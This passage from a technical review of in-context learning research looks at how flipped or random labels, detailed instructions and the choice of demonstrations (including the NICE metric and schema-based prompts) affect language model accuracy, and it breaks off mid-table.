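Changing labels can also alter how often each one appears in the prompt, and GPT-3-era models tended to predict frequent labels. To control for this, Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in datasets where some were much more common than others. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the match between inputs and labels mattered apart from label frequency.

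### Flipped labels

Random labels give a model no consistent rule to learn, so it does better by ignoring them. Flipped labels are a better test of whether a model learns from its prompt, because they follow a clear rule that contradicts what it learned in training. In a flipped sentiment task, every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review is labeled "positive".

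Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six tasks with two labels each in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used 16 demonstrations per label and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the flipped demonstrations would therefore score below 50%. If it normally scored 80%, reversing all its usual answers would lower its score to 20%.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels to 22.5% when the labels were flipped, so it largely followed the flipped labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears as models grow. But even the 175-billion-weight version of the original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, so size was not the only factor.

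Later results also count against a strict size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights learned flipped versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made the open models LLaMA and Falcon significantly less accurate, so these models were using the labels too.

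Krishna Kumar (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on SST-2's film reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped, so it followed the flipped rule only about half the time. The prompt also included an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted both that instruction and the model's training.

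One explanation is that overriding a label's familiar meaning takes more evidence than eight demonstrations provide. The sentiment scores had fallen by 5 to 10 points with one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, and Wei and colleagues had used 32. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned to flip sentiment labels but needed many more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona. These findings make this explanation more likely than Krishna Kumar's, which is that small models cannot reverse the meaning of labels.

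Another of Krishna Kumar's results shows that demonstrations can help a lot even when their labels don't follow the correct rule. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, the same Llama model scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 71.6% with demonstrations whose labels were all flipped, and 78.4% with correctly labeled ones. The flipped demonstrations produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the correct ones did.

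Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below random guessing. Instruction tuning had apparently made the model rely more on what the labels usually mean. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, still followed flipped labels, so the effect may depend on how the tuning is done.

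Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning labels that had no relevant meaning. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the real labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size. Such a model can learn from demonstrations, but it probably uses the usual meaning of a familiar label unless the prompt contains good evidence that the label means something else.

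### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a distinction that makes sense of these results. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already knows, then relies on its training to answer. In task learning, it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations.

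If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which label goes with which input. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. Pan and colleagues express this as

p(answer | query, labelled demonstrations) = p(answer | query, inputs, labels)

where the right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels but not the pairing between them.

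They compared three kinds of prompt to separate the two abilities:

| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct labels, in words | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Permitted labels drawn at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | A number for each correct label, in a prompt that does not describe the task | Learning |

In the abstract setting, positive reviews might all be labeled 1 and negative ones 0. The researchers reassigned the numbers for every query, because even "0" is slightly associated with negative reviews.

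Pan and colleagues ran all three settings on 16 classification datasets, using versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and Meta's OPT with 350 million to 175 billion weights. In the random setting, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points more accurate than guessing with eight demonstrations. Using larger models or more demonstrations barely changed accuracy in that setting, but both raised it in the abstract setting. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with numbers as labels as they did with the real labels.

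Model size helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Most of their models had no more than 13 billion weights, and Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap between correct and random labels in small models. The gap widened in larger models, which were better able to learn from the pairing of inputs with labels.

The abstract setting may overstate how much models learn. A model that sees glowing reviews labelled 1 and scathing ones labelled 0 could recognise the task as sentiment classification and learn only which number stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues accept that this might be an advanced form of recognition. The TREC convention requires a different kind of learning, because the labels keep most of their usual meaning but the boundary between "entity" and "human being" moves. Tests with random or abstract labels don't measure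 how well a model learns a boundary like that.

Researchers have also looked for the two abilities inside models. A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that favoured the whole set of permitted labels and heads that favoured the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B, using seven classification datasets, including TREC.

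Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, most answers were still permitted labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The two abilities therefore depend on at least partly separate components.

Yang, Cho and Inoue next gave the model prompts without demonstrations and added in the output that the recognition heads had produced when demonstrations were present. Accuracy rose to about the level reached with demonstrations. Adding the learning heads' output helped less. On these tasks, the model without demonstrations mainly lacked information about the labels, which an instruction could supply by listing them. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels to recognise, the learning heads' output helped more.

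### Do instructions and demonstrations have the same effect inside the model?

If a description and a set of demonstrations specify the same task, they might put the model into the same internal state. One way to test this uses function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced. A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from a model's attention heads, that can make the model perform a task when added to its internal state. To find one for a task such as giving the opposite of a word, they took these steps:

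1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much more probable the correct answer becomes.
4. Select the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, and add up their averages from step 1 for the chosen task.

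The effect measured in step 3 is

effect = p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, replaced output) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The sum in step 4 is the function vector. Todd and colleagues added it to GPT-J's internal state when the prompt contained only a query. Across six simple tasks, including translation and naming capital cities, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. They counted only queries that GPT-J could answer with ten demonstrations, so the vector reproduced more than half of the demonstrations' effect.

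*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions. It replaced the shuffled demonstrations with text that did not describe the task, such as an encyclopedia passage of similar length. The resulting vectors also worked. In the best models, they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% with no other description of the task.

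The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 most influential for demonstrations had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction tuning. The overlap is small, but two random groups of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none.

Adding both vectors generally raised accuracy more than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues took this as a sign that instructions and demonstrations provide complementary information, which would support using both in a prompt. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. The researchers also left out some classification tasks because short instructions did not make the answer format clear, a problem that more detailed instructions might have solved.

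Other methods find more overlap between instructions and demonstrations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. When the task is to give a word's opposite, these heads produce words such as "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of such heads in Llama 3.1 8B were active for both instructions and demonstrations. When the researchers transferred the heads' average outputs to prompts with no description of the task, outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects.

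These heads only partly explain performance, accounting for 10% to 90% of it depending on the task. For most tasks, adding demonstrations activated more of these heads or strengthened their output, and accuracy also rose. But an ambiguous demonstration could activate heads for the wrong task. In one prompt meant to get the model to name a product's maker, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" led it to name a country instead.

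*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) also found a shared representation for instructions and demonstrations, in models that process both images and text. The results may conflict partly because the methods differ in what they can detect. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors did not trigger tasks at all in Google's Gemma 3 models, although those models can perform tasks from a prompt. Low overlap between function vectors is therefore weak evidence that instructions and demonstrations have nothing in common.

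An instruction could replace demonstrations without using the same attention heads, as long as it leads the model to the same answers. Comparing the answers is therefore a more direct test than comparing the heads.

### Which demonstrations could words replace?

If demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows, an instruction should easily replace them, and it should matter little which ones a prompt contains. SST-2 is probably such a task, because "Label each review as positive or negative" describes it almost completely. Demonstrations that teach a new rule should be harder to replace, and choosing them well should help more, since each may show a different part of the rule.

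Choosing examples can help even when the prompt lists every label. Wang and Jia's prompts named all 77 banking intents, yet selecting demonstrations still raised accuracy on every model. A model may not be able to infer the boundary between two similar intents from their names alone.

But some new rules, such as TREC's convention for teams and companies, are easy to state. An instruction should therefore be able to replace even demonstrations that teach a new rule, if the prompt writer knows the rule and the model can follow a description of it.

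## Does choosing examples still help when the instruction is detailed?

On many tasks, choosing demonstrations carefully seems to add little once the instruction is detailed. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo classified TREC questions about equally well with similar and dissimilar demonstrations if the prompt explained the labels. Without an instruction, the choice made a large difference. The evidence for a general rule is weaker, because the choice hardly mattered on most of the study's other tasks even without an instruction. In a 2026 study of political texts, similar demonstrations raised scores considerably on two of three datasets, even when the prompt defined the categories.

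### Instructions with increasing detail

Srivastava and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, wrote several instructions for each task, with more detail at each step. For SST-2's film reviews, they used these:

| Instruction | What it contained |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the prompt had only demonstrations and the query |
| Task definition | A request to "classify the given movie review based on the sentiment expressed" |
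| Label names | The same request, with "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers |
| Label meanings | A rule for each label: answer "positive" if keywords or phrases show that the reviewer's overall opinion is positive, and likewise for "negative" |
| Misleading | The same rules with the two labels swapped |

They wrote the instructions for all nine tasks using a standard template, so that the results would not depend on unusually clever wording. This took them less than an hour.

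On SST-2, explaining what the labels mean adds almost nothing to their names, because anyone who knows the word "positive" could guess the rule. TREC's labels need much more explanation, such as how to classify questions about teams and companies.

Some tasks require a structured answer and have no short list of labels. For these, the most detailed instruction gave rules for the output. One such task is MTOP, in which the model turns a request to a digital assistant into a code. For "When will my next alarm start?", the correct code is

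[IN:GET_ALARM [SL:ORDINAL next ] ]

where IN marks what the user wants and SL marks a detail of the request. The rules for MTOP explained how to arrange and nest the brackets, but they did not list the permitted names. A model would have to learn from a demonstration, or guess, that the name is GET_ALARM and not something like CHECK_ALARM. The "detailed" instruction for MTOP therefore left out information that the detailed instructions for classification tasks contained.

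### How NICE measures the effect of the choice

To measure how much the choice of demonstrations mattered, Srivastava and colleagues introduced a ratio called NICE, short for Normalized Invariability to Choice of Examples. They calculated it separately for each task and instruction:

1. For each query, rank the candidate pool by cosine similarity to the query, and split it into ten groups, from the nearest tenth to the farthest.
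2. Draw ten random sets of demonstrations from each group, and run the model once with each set.
3. Average each group's results over all its sets and all the queries.
4. Divide the mean of the ten group scores by the highest of them.

If S₁ to S₁₀ are the group scores, then

NICE = mean(S₁, …, S₁₀) / max(S₁, …, S₁₀)

The invented scores below show the calculation with five groups.

| | Task A | Task B |
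|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (nearest) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Group 2 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Group 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Group 4 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Group 5 (farthest) | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| NICE | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.82 = 0.98 |

A prompt writer who picks a group at random loses, on average, a share of the best group's score equal to 1 minus NICE. That share is 17% on task A and 2% on task B. Ordinary random selection differs slightly because it mixes demonstrations from several groups in one prompt.

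NICE is at most 1, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum. With ten groups, it is at least 0.1, the value it takes if only one group ever leads to a correct answer. Doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, so NICE can be used to compare tasks with different scoring scales.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because guesses are correct more often on some tasks than on others. Suppose that on a task with two equally common labels, the best group scores 0.95 and the other nine score 0.50, no better than guessing. Any improvement over guessing then depends almost entirely on the demonstrations, but NICE is still 0.57. On MTOP, where guessing almost never produces a correct code, the same dependence would give a value near 0.1.

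### What the detailed instructions changed

Srivastava and colleagues used 50 random queries for each task, with candidate pools of 5,900 to 10,000 labelled examples. Their main NICE results are for GPT-4-Turbo with four demonstrations per prompt:

| Task | What the model has to do | NICE, no instruction | NICE, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label film reviews positive or negative | 0.99 | 1.00 |
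| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MedQA | Answer multiple-choice medical exam questions | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| TREC | Sort questions by the type of answer they ask for | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| FinQA | Answer questions about financial data | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SST-5 | Sort film reviews into five grades | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| NL2BASH | Turn an English request into a Bash command | 0.85 | 0.85 |
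| MTOP | Turn a request to an assistant into a nested code | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Break | Split a complex question into steps | 0.43 | 0.20 |

On TREC, a random group of examples scored 48% below the best group without an instruction, but only 2% below it with a detailed one. No other task's gap shrank nearly as much. On five of the others, a random group already scored at least 91% as high as the best group without an instruction, so there was little room to improve. The gap did not change on NL2BASH, and on Break the choice of examples apparently mattered more with the detailed instruction. Across the eight tasks other than TREC, the ratio of the random group's score to the best group's fell by an average of 0.01.

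The table suggests that, for GPT-4-Turbo with an instruction, random demonstrations are probably good enough on sentiment, MNLI and MedQA, but they were nearly good enough on those tasks without one. TREC is the only task where adding an instruction clearly made the choice of demonstrations unimportant.

The labels may explain why TREC was so sensitive to the choice of demonstrations without an instruction. If its six labels were equally common, four random demonstrations would include the right one about half the time. When the right label is missing from the prompt and there is no instruction, a model may use a different name for the category. The nearest group of demonstrations would include the right label more often, as similar requests did on BANKING77. Listing the six labels in the instruction could therefore account for much of the drop in sensitivity. The NICE values compare no instruction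 with the most detailed one, so they don't show how much the explanations of the labels added.

Srivastava and colleagues repeated most of the measurements on three more models. These are the four tasks with the lowest values for GPT-4-Turbo, showing the change from no instruction to a detailed one:

| Task | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.52 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.97 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.49 → 0.85 |
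| NL2BASH | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| MTOP | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.33 |
| Break | 0.43 → 0.20 | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.89 |

The rise on TREC appears in all four models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MTOP, NICE never exceeded 0.42. On Break, however, it rose to between 0.82 and 0.89 for three of the models, and only the GPT-4-Turbo result suggests that the choice of examples matters more when the instruction is detailed.

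The results for the other models also support the general claim somewhat more than those for GPT-4-Turbo. Even without TREC, their average NICE rose by 0.04 to 0.06. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral, most of that increase came from MTOP and Break.

### How precise are these figures?

NICE tends to come out slightly below 1 even when the choice makes no difference, because chance puts one group ahead of the others and the formula divides by that group's score. The size of this bias can be estimated. Each group score averages 50 × 10 = 500 answers. If every answer has an 80% chance of being correct, whichever demonstrations are used, the standard error of a group score is

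√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

The highest of ten such scores will be about 1.5 standard errors above the average, or roughly 0.83. NICE would then be about 0.80 / 0.83, or 0.97. If the average accuracy were 55%, NICE would be about 0.94. The bias would be smaller if the model got most queries consistently right or consistently wrong. Even so, values from about 0.94 up are hard to distinguish from complete insensitivity to the choice of examples, and the small rises on SST-2, MNLI, FinQA and SST-5 could easily be chance.

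The rise on TREC is far too large for that explanation. But low scores make the ratio much noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo appears to score no more than about 0.06 on MTOP and 0.02 on Break in Srivastava and colleagues' plots. One perfect answer among 50 queries would give a score of 0.02, so a few lucky answers could have produced the fall on Break from 0.43 to 0.20. The other models seem to have scored much higher on Break, so their results are probably better evidence.

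Fifty queries is also a small sample for comparing two methods. If a method gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Testing both methods on the same queries makes the comparison less uncertain, but a 4-point gap would still mean a difference of only two correct answers.

### Selected and random demonstrations compared directly

Srivastava and colleagues also compared three selection methods with random selection, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and eight demonstrations per prompt. The methods were nearest neighbours, BM25 and a determinantal point process, which favours varied sets. They gave the model the selected demonstrations without any instruction and the random ones with a detailed instruction.

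The random demonstrations did about as well or better on SST-2, MNLI, MedQA, TREC and FinQA, and slightly worse on SST-5 and NL2BASH. They did much worse on MTOP and Break.

This is useful for someone who has time to write an instruction or set up a selection method, but not both. It does not show that selection adds nothing to a detailed instruction, because the two prompts differ in both their instructions and how their examples were chosen. Suppose an instruction adds 10 points to a score and selection adds 6, whether they are used separately or together. The prompt with the instruction would score 4 points higher than the one with selected examples, but selecting its examples too would add another 6.

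The study tests the choice of demonstrations under a detailed instruction only by comparing similarity groups, and these groups are coarse. In a pool of 10,000, the nearest tenth contains 1,000 candidates. A nearest-neighbour method picks the closest eight, which may be much more similar to the query than eight drawn at random from those 1,000. NICE could therefore miss a benefit that comes only from very close matches.

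The results for Break suggest that choosing examples sometimes still helps when the instruction is detailed. Srivastava and colleagues report that selected examples had a greater advantage on tasks with lower NICE values. However, they measured that advantage on GPT-3.5-Turbo and compared it with NICE values from GPT-4-Turbo. With a detailed instruction, the NICE value for Break was 0.85 on GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 0.20 on GPT-4-Turbo. At 0.85, we would not expect selection to have such a large advantage.

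They also argue that a trained retriever would not help on tasks with a NICE near 1, since performance hardly varies from one group to another, but they did not test one because of the cost. Groups can have equal averages even when the sets within them score very differently. If half the sets in every group scored 0.9 and the other half scored 0.7, each group would average 0.8 and NICE would be 1. A method that identified the better sets would still gain 10 points over random selection.

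Wang and colleagues' random sets differed in this way on more than a quarter of TREC queries, although explaining the labels might have reduced the differences.

### Changing only the demonstrations

A better test keeps the instruction the same and changes only how the demonstrations are chosen. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, comparing four random demonstrations with the four most similar to the query. They tested five models on nine datasets covering 56 languages, with tasks that included classification, translation and answering questions from a passage.

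XGLM and Llama 2, which are base models, received templates without a separate instruction. The three chat models received an instruction that named and briefly explained the task, such as deciding whether a text entailed another, contradicted it or was neutral. The table shows how scores, which run from 0 to 100, changed when similar demonstrations replaced random ones in ten tests, counting each translation direction as a separate test.

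| Model | Instruction | Average change | Range over the ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | No | +2.2 | 0.0 to +5.6 |
| Llama 2 | No | +2.3 | −0.1 to +6.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Yes | +0.4 | −1.7 to +2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | +0.2 | −2.1 to +3.0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.9 |

With the instruction in place, choosing similar demonstrations added less than half a point on average, and no chat model gained more than 3 points on any test. This result supports Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion more directly than their own comparison of selection methods does. The comparison is also finer than the one between their similarity groups, because it used the four nearest demonstrations.

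The instruction may not have caused the difference between the base and chat models, because the chat models had also gone through instruction tuning. That tuning may have made them less dependent on demonstrations whatever the prompt. Separating the two effects would require running the same chat model with and without the instruction.

### Correct and random labels

Assigning random labels to the demonstrations, as Min and colleagues had done, can also show whether a model gets the rule from the instruction. Srivastava and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. For tasks with structured answers, they shuffled the correct outputs among the demonstrations.

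The advantage of correct labels shrank as the instructions became more detailed. It became negligible on the six tasks that require a label or a short answer, but shrank more slowly on NL2BASH, MTOP and Break. The misleading instruction lowered accuracy on classification tasks, which shows that the model relied on the instruction as well as the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on XQuAD and TyDiQA, in which a model answers questions from a passage. They ran each model with their usual instruction, then with a version that also specified the output format. For the corrupted demonstrations, they replaced each answer with a random one from the demonstration data. The table shows how many points the corrupted answers cost:

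| Model | XQuAD, usual instruction | XQuAD, format added | TyDiQA, usual instruction | TyDiQA, format added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.6 | −0.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 |

Here the model and demonstrations stay the same while the instruction changes, so the results are good evidence that a detailed instruction can replace part of what demonstrations provide. For GPT-4, the format instruction removed nearly all the damage from corrupted answers, but it barely helped Llama 2-Chat.

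Correct answers in the demonstrations had apparently helped GPT-4 mainly by showing it how to format its own. Consistent with this, adding the format instruction to correct demonstrations raised its raw XQuAD score from 73.2 to 79.3, although the instruction gave no further guidance on finding the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test similar demonstrations with the new instruction, so we don't know whether the instruction also made choosing examples less useful.

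### Which details matter?

A long instruction may contain a lot that a model does not need. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of a task definition are useful. They labelled the content of definitions for hundreds of tasks, separating descriptions of the input, the action and the output. For classification tasks, they also separated the list of labels from the explanations of each label.

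They then removed one kind of content at a time, trained a model on the shortened definitions and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. Every prompt contained two demonstrations. These are the classification results for their largest model, T5-XL (3 billion weights). The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Task definition | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70.8 |
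| Without descriptions of the input | 64.9 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 61.3 |
| Without the list of labels | 60.5 |
| Without any information about labels | 55.3 |
| No definition | 55.6 |
| Task category, domain, type of reasoning and list of labels only | 73.4 |

Without information about the labels, the rest of the definition did not help. Descriptions of the input mattered less. Removing them lowered T5-XL's score by about 6 points on classification and 2 points over all tasks, while the next smaller model improved slightly.

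When the model had not seen the labels in training, removing the list of label names lowered performance by 15.9 points, more than the 6.1 points lost by removing the explanations. When it had seen them, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered performance by 13.2 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that explanations help a model distinguish between different uses of the same label. TREC's "human being" label may need explaining for a similar reason.

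In a second experiment, the researchers deleted phrases from each definition when doing so did not lower performance on a set of examples. For T5-XL, only 41% of the text remained, and the model's average score on fresh examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The method kept 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the main descriptions of the input.

A detailed instruction can therefore be short. The best result in the table came from a brief instruction that didn't explain the labels, possibly because the task category and domain already made their meanings clear. But Yin and colleagues' models were small, and larger ones may make better use of other details. Removing secondary information about inputs and outputs hardly affected the two smaller models, but it lowered T5-XL's score by about 1.5 points across all tasks.

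### Results from 2025 and 2026

All four models in the NICE study came out in 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated its experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. Some recent studies test parts of the question, with mixed results.

*FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models that process images and text, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 from 2025. It used nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and reasoning about events, and compared random demonstrations with ones similar to the question. Instruction-tuned models gained little from either kind and sometimes did worse than with no demonstrations. Similar demonstrations had no consistent advantage over random ones. These results are consistent with those of NICE, but *FewMMBench* did not vary how detailed the instruction was, and each question offered two to four possible answers, so the permitted outputs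 were always clear. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

However, in Wang and Jia's tests, choosing examples helped the 2025 model GPT-OSS 20B on BANKING77 but not on CLINC150. The prompt in these tests only named the intents.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with definitions from codebooks, the written guides researchers use to classify texts consistently. It compared a prompt containing only the codebook with one that also had the 8 to 20 labelled examples nearest to the text being classified. The CCC dataset contains news reports of protests in the United States, BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, and Manifesto contains sentences from party platforms. The models were older, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are weighted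 F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned texts in each category.

| Dataset | Model | Codebook only | Nearest examples only | Codebook and nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (8 categories) | Mistral 7B | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| CCC | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.639 |
| BFRS (12 categories) | Mistral 7B | 0.548 | 0.778 | 0.774 |
| BFRS | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.704 | 0.805 | 0.806 |
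| Manifesto (49 categories) | Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.551 |
| Manifesto | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.485 | 0.610 | 0.570 |

On BFRS and Manifesto, adding the nearest examples to the codebook raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.23. Random examples lowered F1 on every dataset with both models, so the gains came from choosing relevant examples. On CCC, the nearest examples made little difference when the codebook was present.

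When the prompt already contained good examples, adding the codebook barely improved the score and sometimes lowered it. On these tasks, well-chosen examples made a detailed description unnecessary, which is the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues found on TREC.

One reason may be that the models did not follow the definitions closely. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave each label the definition of a different category and included no demonstrations. Mistral 7B's answers matched the reassigned definitions on only 11% of CCC texts, 13% of BFRS texts and 3% of Manifesto texts. The test is extreme because following the definitions meant using labels against their ordinary meanings. A model that fails it might still use a definition to decide a borderline case.

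The nearest examples also supplied information about the particular text being classified. When Mishra and colleagues gave each text the most common label among its neighbours, without using a language model, they recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on BFRS and Manifesto. Those labels record how human annotators classified very similar texts, including decisions that the codebook may not explain. The similarity groups in the NICE study would capture much less of this benefit, because even the nearest group contained a tenth of the pool.

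## When does the choice of examples still matter?

The choice of examples still matters when answering a query requires specific information that the instruction leaves out, such as the name of a function or a word in an unfamiliar language. This is often the case for tasks with structured answers. Adding the missing information to the prompt makes choosing examples less useful, but in one set of tests retrieving similar examples still added about 10 points. Correct examples that differ from the query in certain ways can also mislead small models, although they barely affect the largest recent models.

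### Answers that follow a schema

Srivastava and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered most on MTOP, Break and NL2BASH, where answers have to follow an output schema. MTOP shows why. For the request "Has Angelika Kratzer video messaged me?", the correct code is

[IN:GET_MESSAGE [SL:CONTACT Angelika Kratzer ] [SL:TYPE_CONTENT video ] [SL:RECIPIENT me ] ]

The request contains "Angelika Kratzer", "video" and "me", but the model has to get the four label names from somewhere else. Even a near-synonym such as READ_MESSAGE would be wrong, because scoring requires an exact match.

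A demonstration with a similar request, such as one asking whether someone has sent a text, would probably contain GET_MESSAGE and CONTACT. A random one might be about an alarm and contain neither. If one of these names appears in 1% of the candidate pool, there is only about an 8% chance that at least one of eight random demonstrations includes it.

The most detailed MTOP instruction did not list the permitted names, so the task's low NICE value of 0.38 with that instruction is weak evidence that no instruction could replace well-chosen examples.

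The other two tasks have less obvious conventions. Break's answers are lists of steps, and there is often more than one sensible way to split a question. NL2BASH uses Bash, a common command language that models have probably seen often in training. But its score measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference command, and different commands can do the same job. Similar examples may raise the score partly by showing which commands the reference writers preferred.

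### Adding the schema to the prompt

Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, tested the fuller instructions that MTOP lacked. They gave GPT-3.5 ten random demonstrations and asked it to turn requests into short programs. Some prompts also listed every available function with its input and output types. The three tasks were questions about US geography (GeoQuery), calendar requests (SMCalFlow) and questions about a social network (Overnight).

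Each test used three random sets of demonstrations, so the standard deviation roughly shows how much the choice mattered. These results are for Python programs. The "new combinations" rows are for requests whose structure does not appear in the training data.

| Task | Accuracy, no description | Accuracy, full description | Standard deviation, no description | Standard deviation, full description |
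|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 72.6 | 84.4 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 54.6 | 84.4 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| SMCalFlow | 58.0 | 69.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| SMCalFlow, new combinations | 28.0 | 66.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Overnight | 62.8 | 64.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Overnight, new combinations | 69.2 | 72.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

On GeoQuery, the description almost eliminated the differences between sets of examples. This suggests that the choice of examples can matter little on a structured task once the prompt lists the names the model needs. The other tasks show no clear pattern, and three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

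The description was also more useful when the model knew the programming language. With GeoQuery's original specialised language, the description raised accuracy from 37.6% to 61.0%, but the standard deviation only fell from 4.3 to 3.9 points.

Examples are an inefficient way to convey a long list of functions. When Bogin and colleagues chose ten GeoQuery examples to cover as many functions as possible, they covered only 68% to 81% of them. On GeoQuery and SMCalFlow, one Python example with the description worked better than 25 without it.

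They also tried SQL, a language for querying databases, on GeoQuery. Adding the database's schema to the prompt raised accuracy from 65.7% to 73.1% on ordinary questions, and from 45.6% to 62.7% in a test of generalisation to different program lengths. The schema therefore helps, but these results don't show whether it makes the choice of examples less important.

Even a full list of functions leaves some conventions unexplained. When a user asked for drinks with "boss", GPT-3.5 searched for a person called "boss" instead of using the function for finding someone's manager. It also failed to interpret a person's "skip" as their manager's manager. A similar example could show either convention, or the instruction could state it if the writer thought to include it.

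### Retrieved examples with a grammar

A grammar describes an output schema more formally, using rules for building valid answers, such as a rule that a date can be "Monday" or "Wednesday". *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that putting a complete grammar before the demonstrations did not help Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, in preliminary tests.

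The researchers had more success when each demonstration included a small grammar with only the rules its answer used. For a new query, Codex wrote a small grammar and then an answer that followed it. The researchers tested this with a fixed set of demonstrations and with demonstrations retrieved for each query. The Overnight questions in these tests were about arrangements of blocks.

| Task | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples | Fixed examples with grammars | Retrieved examples with grammars |
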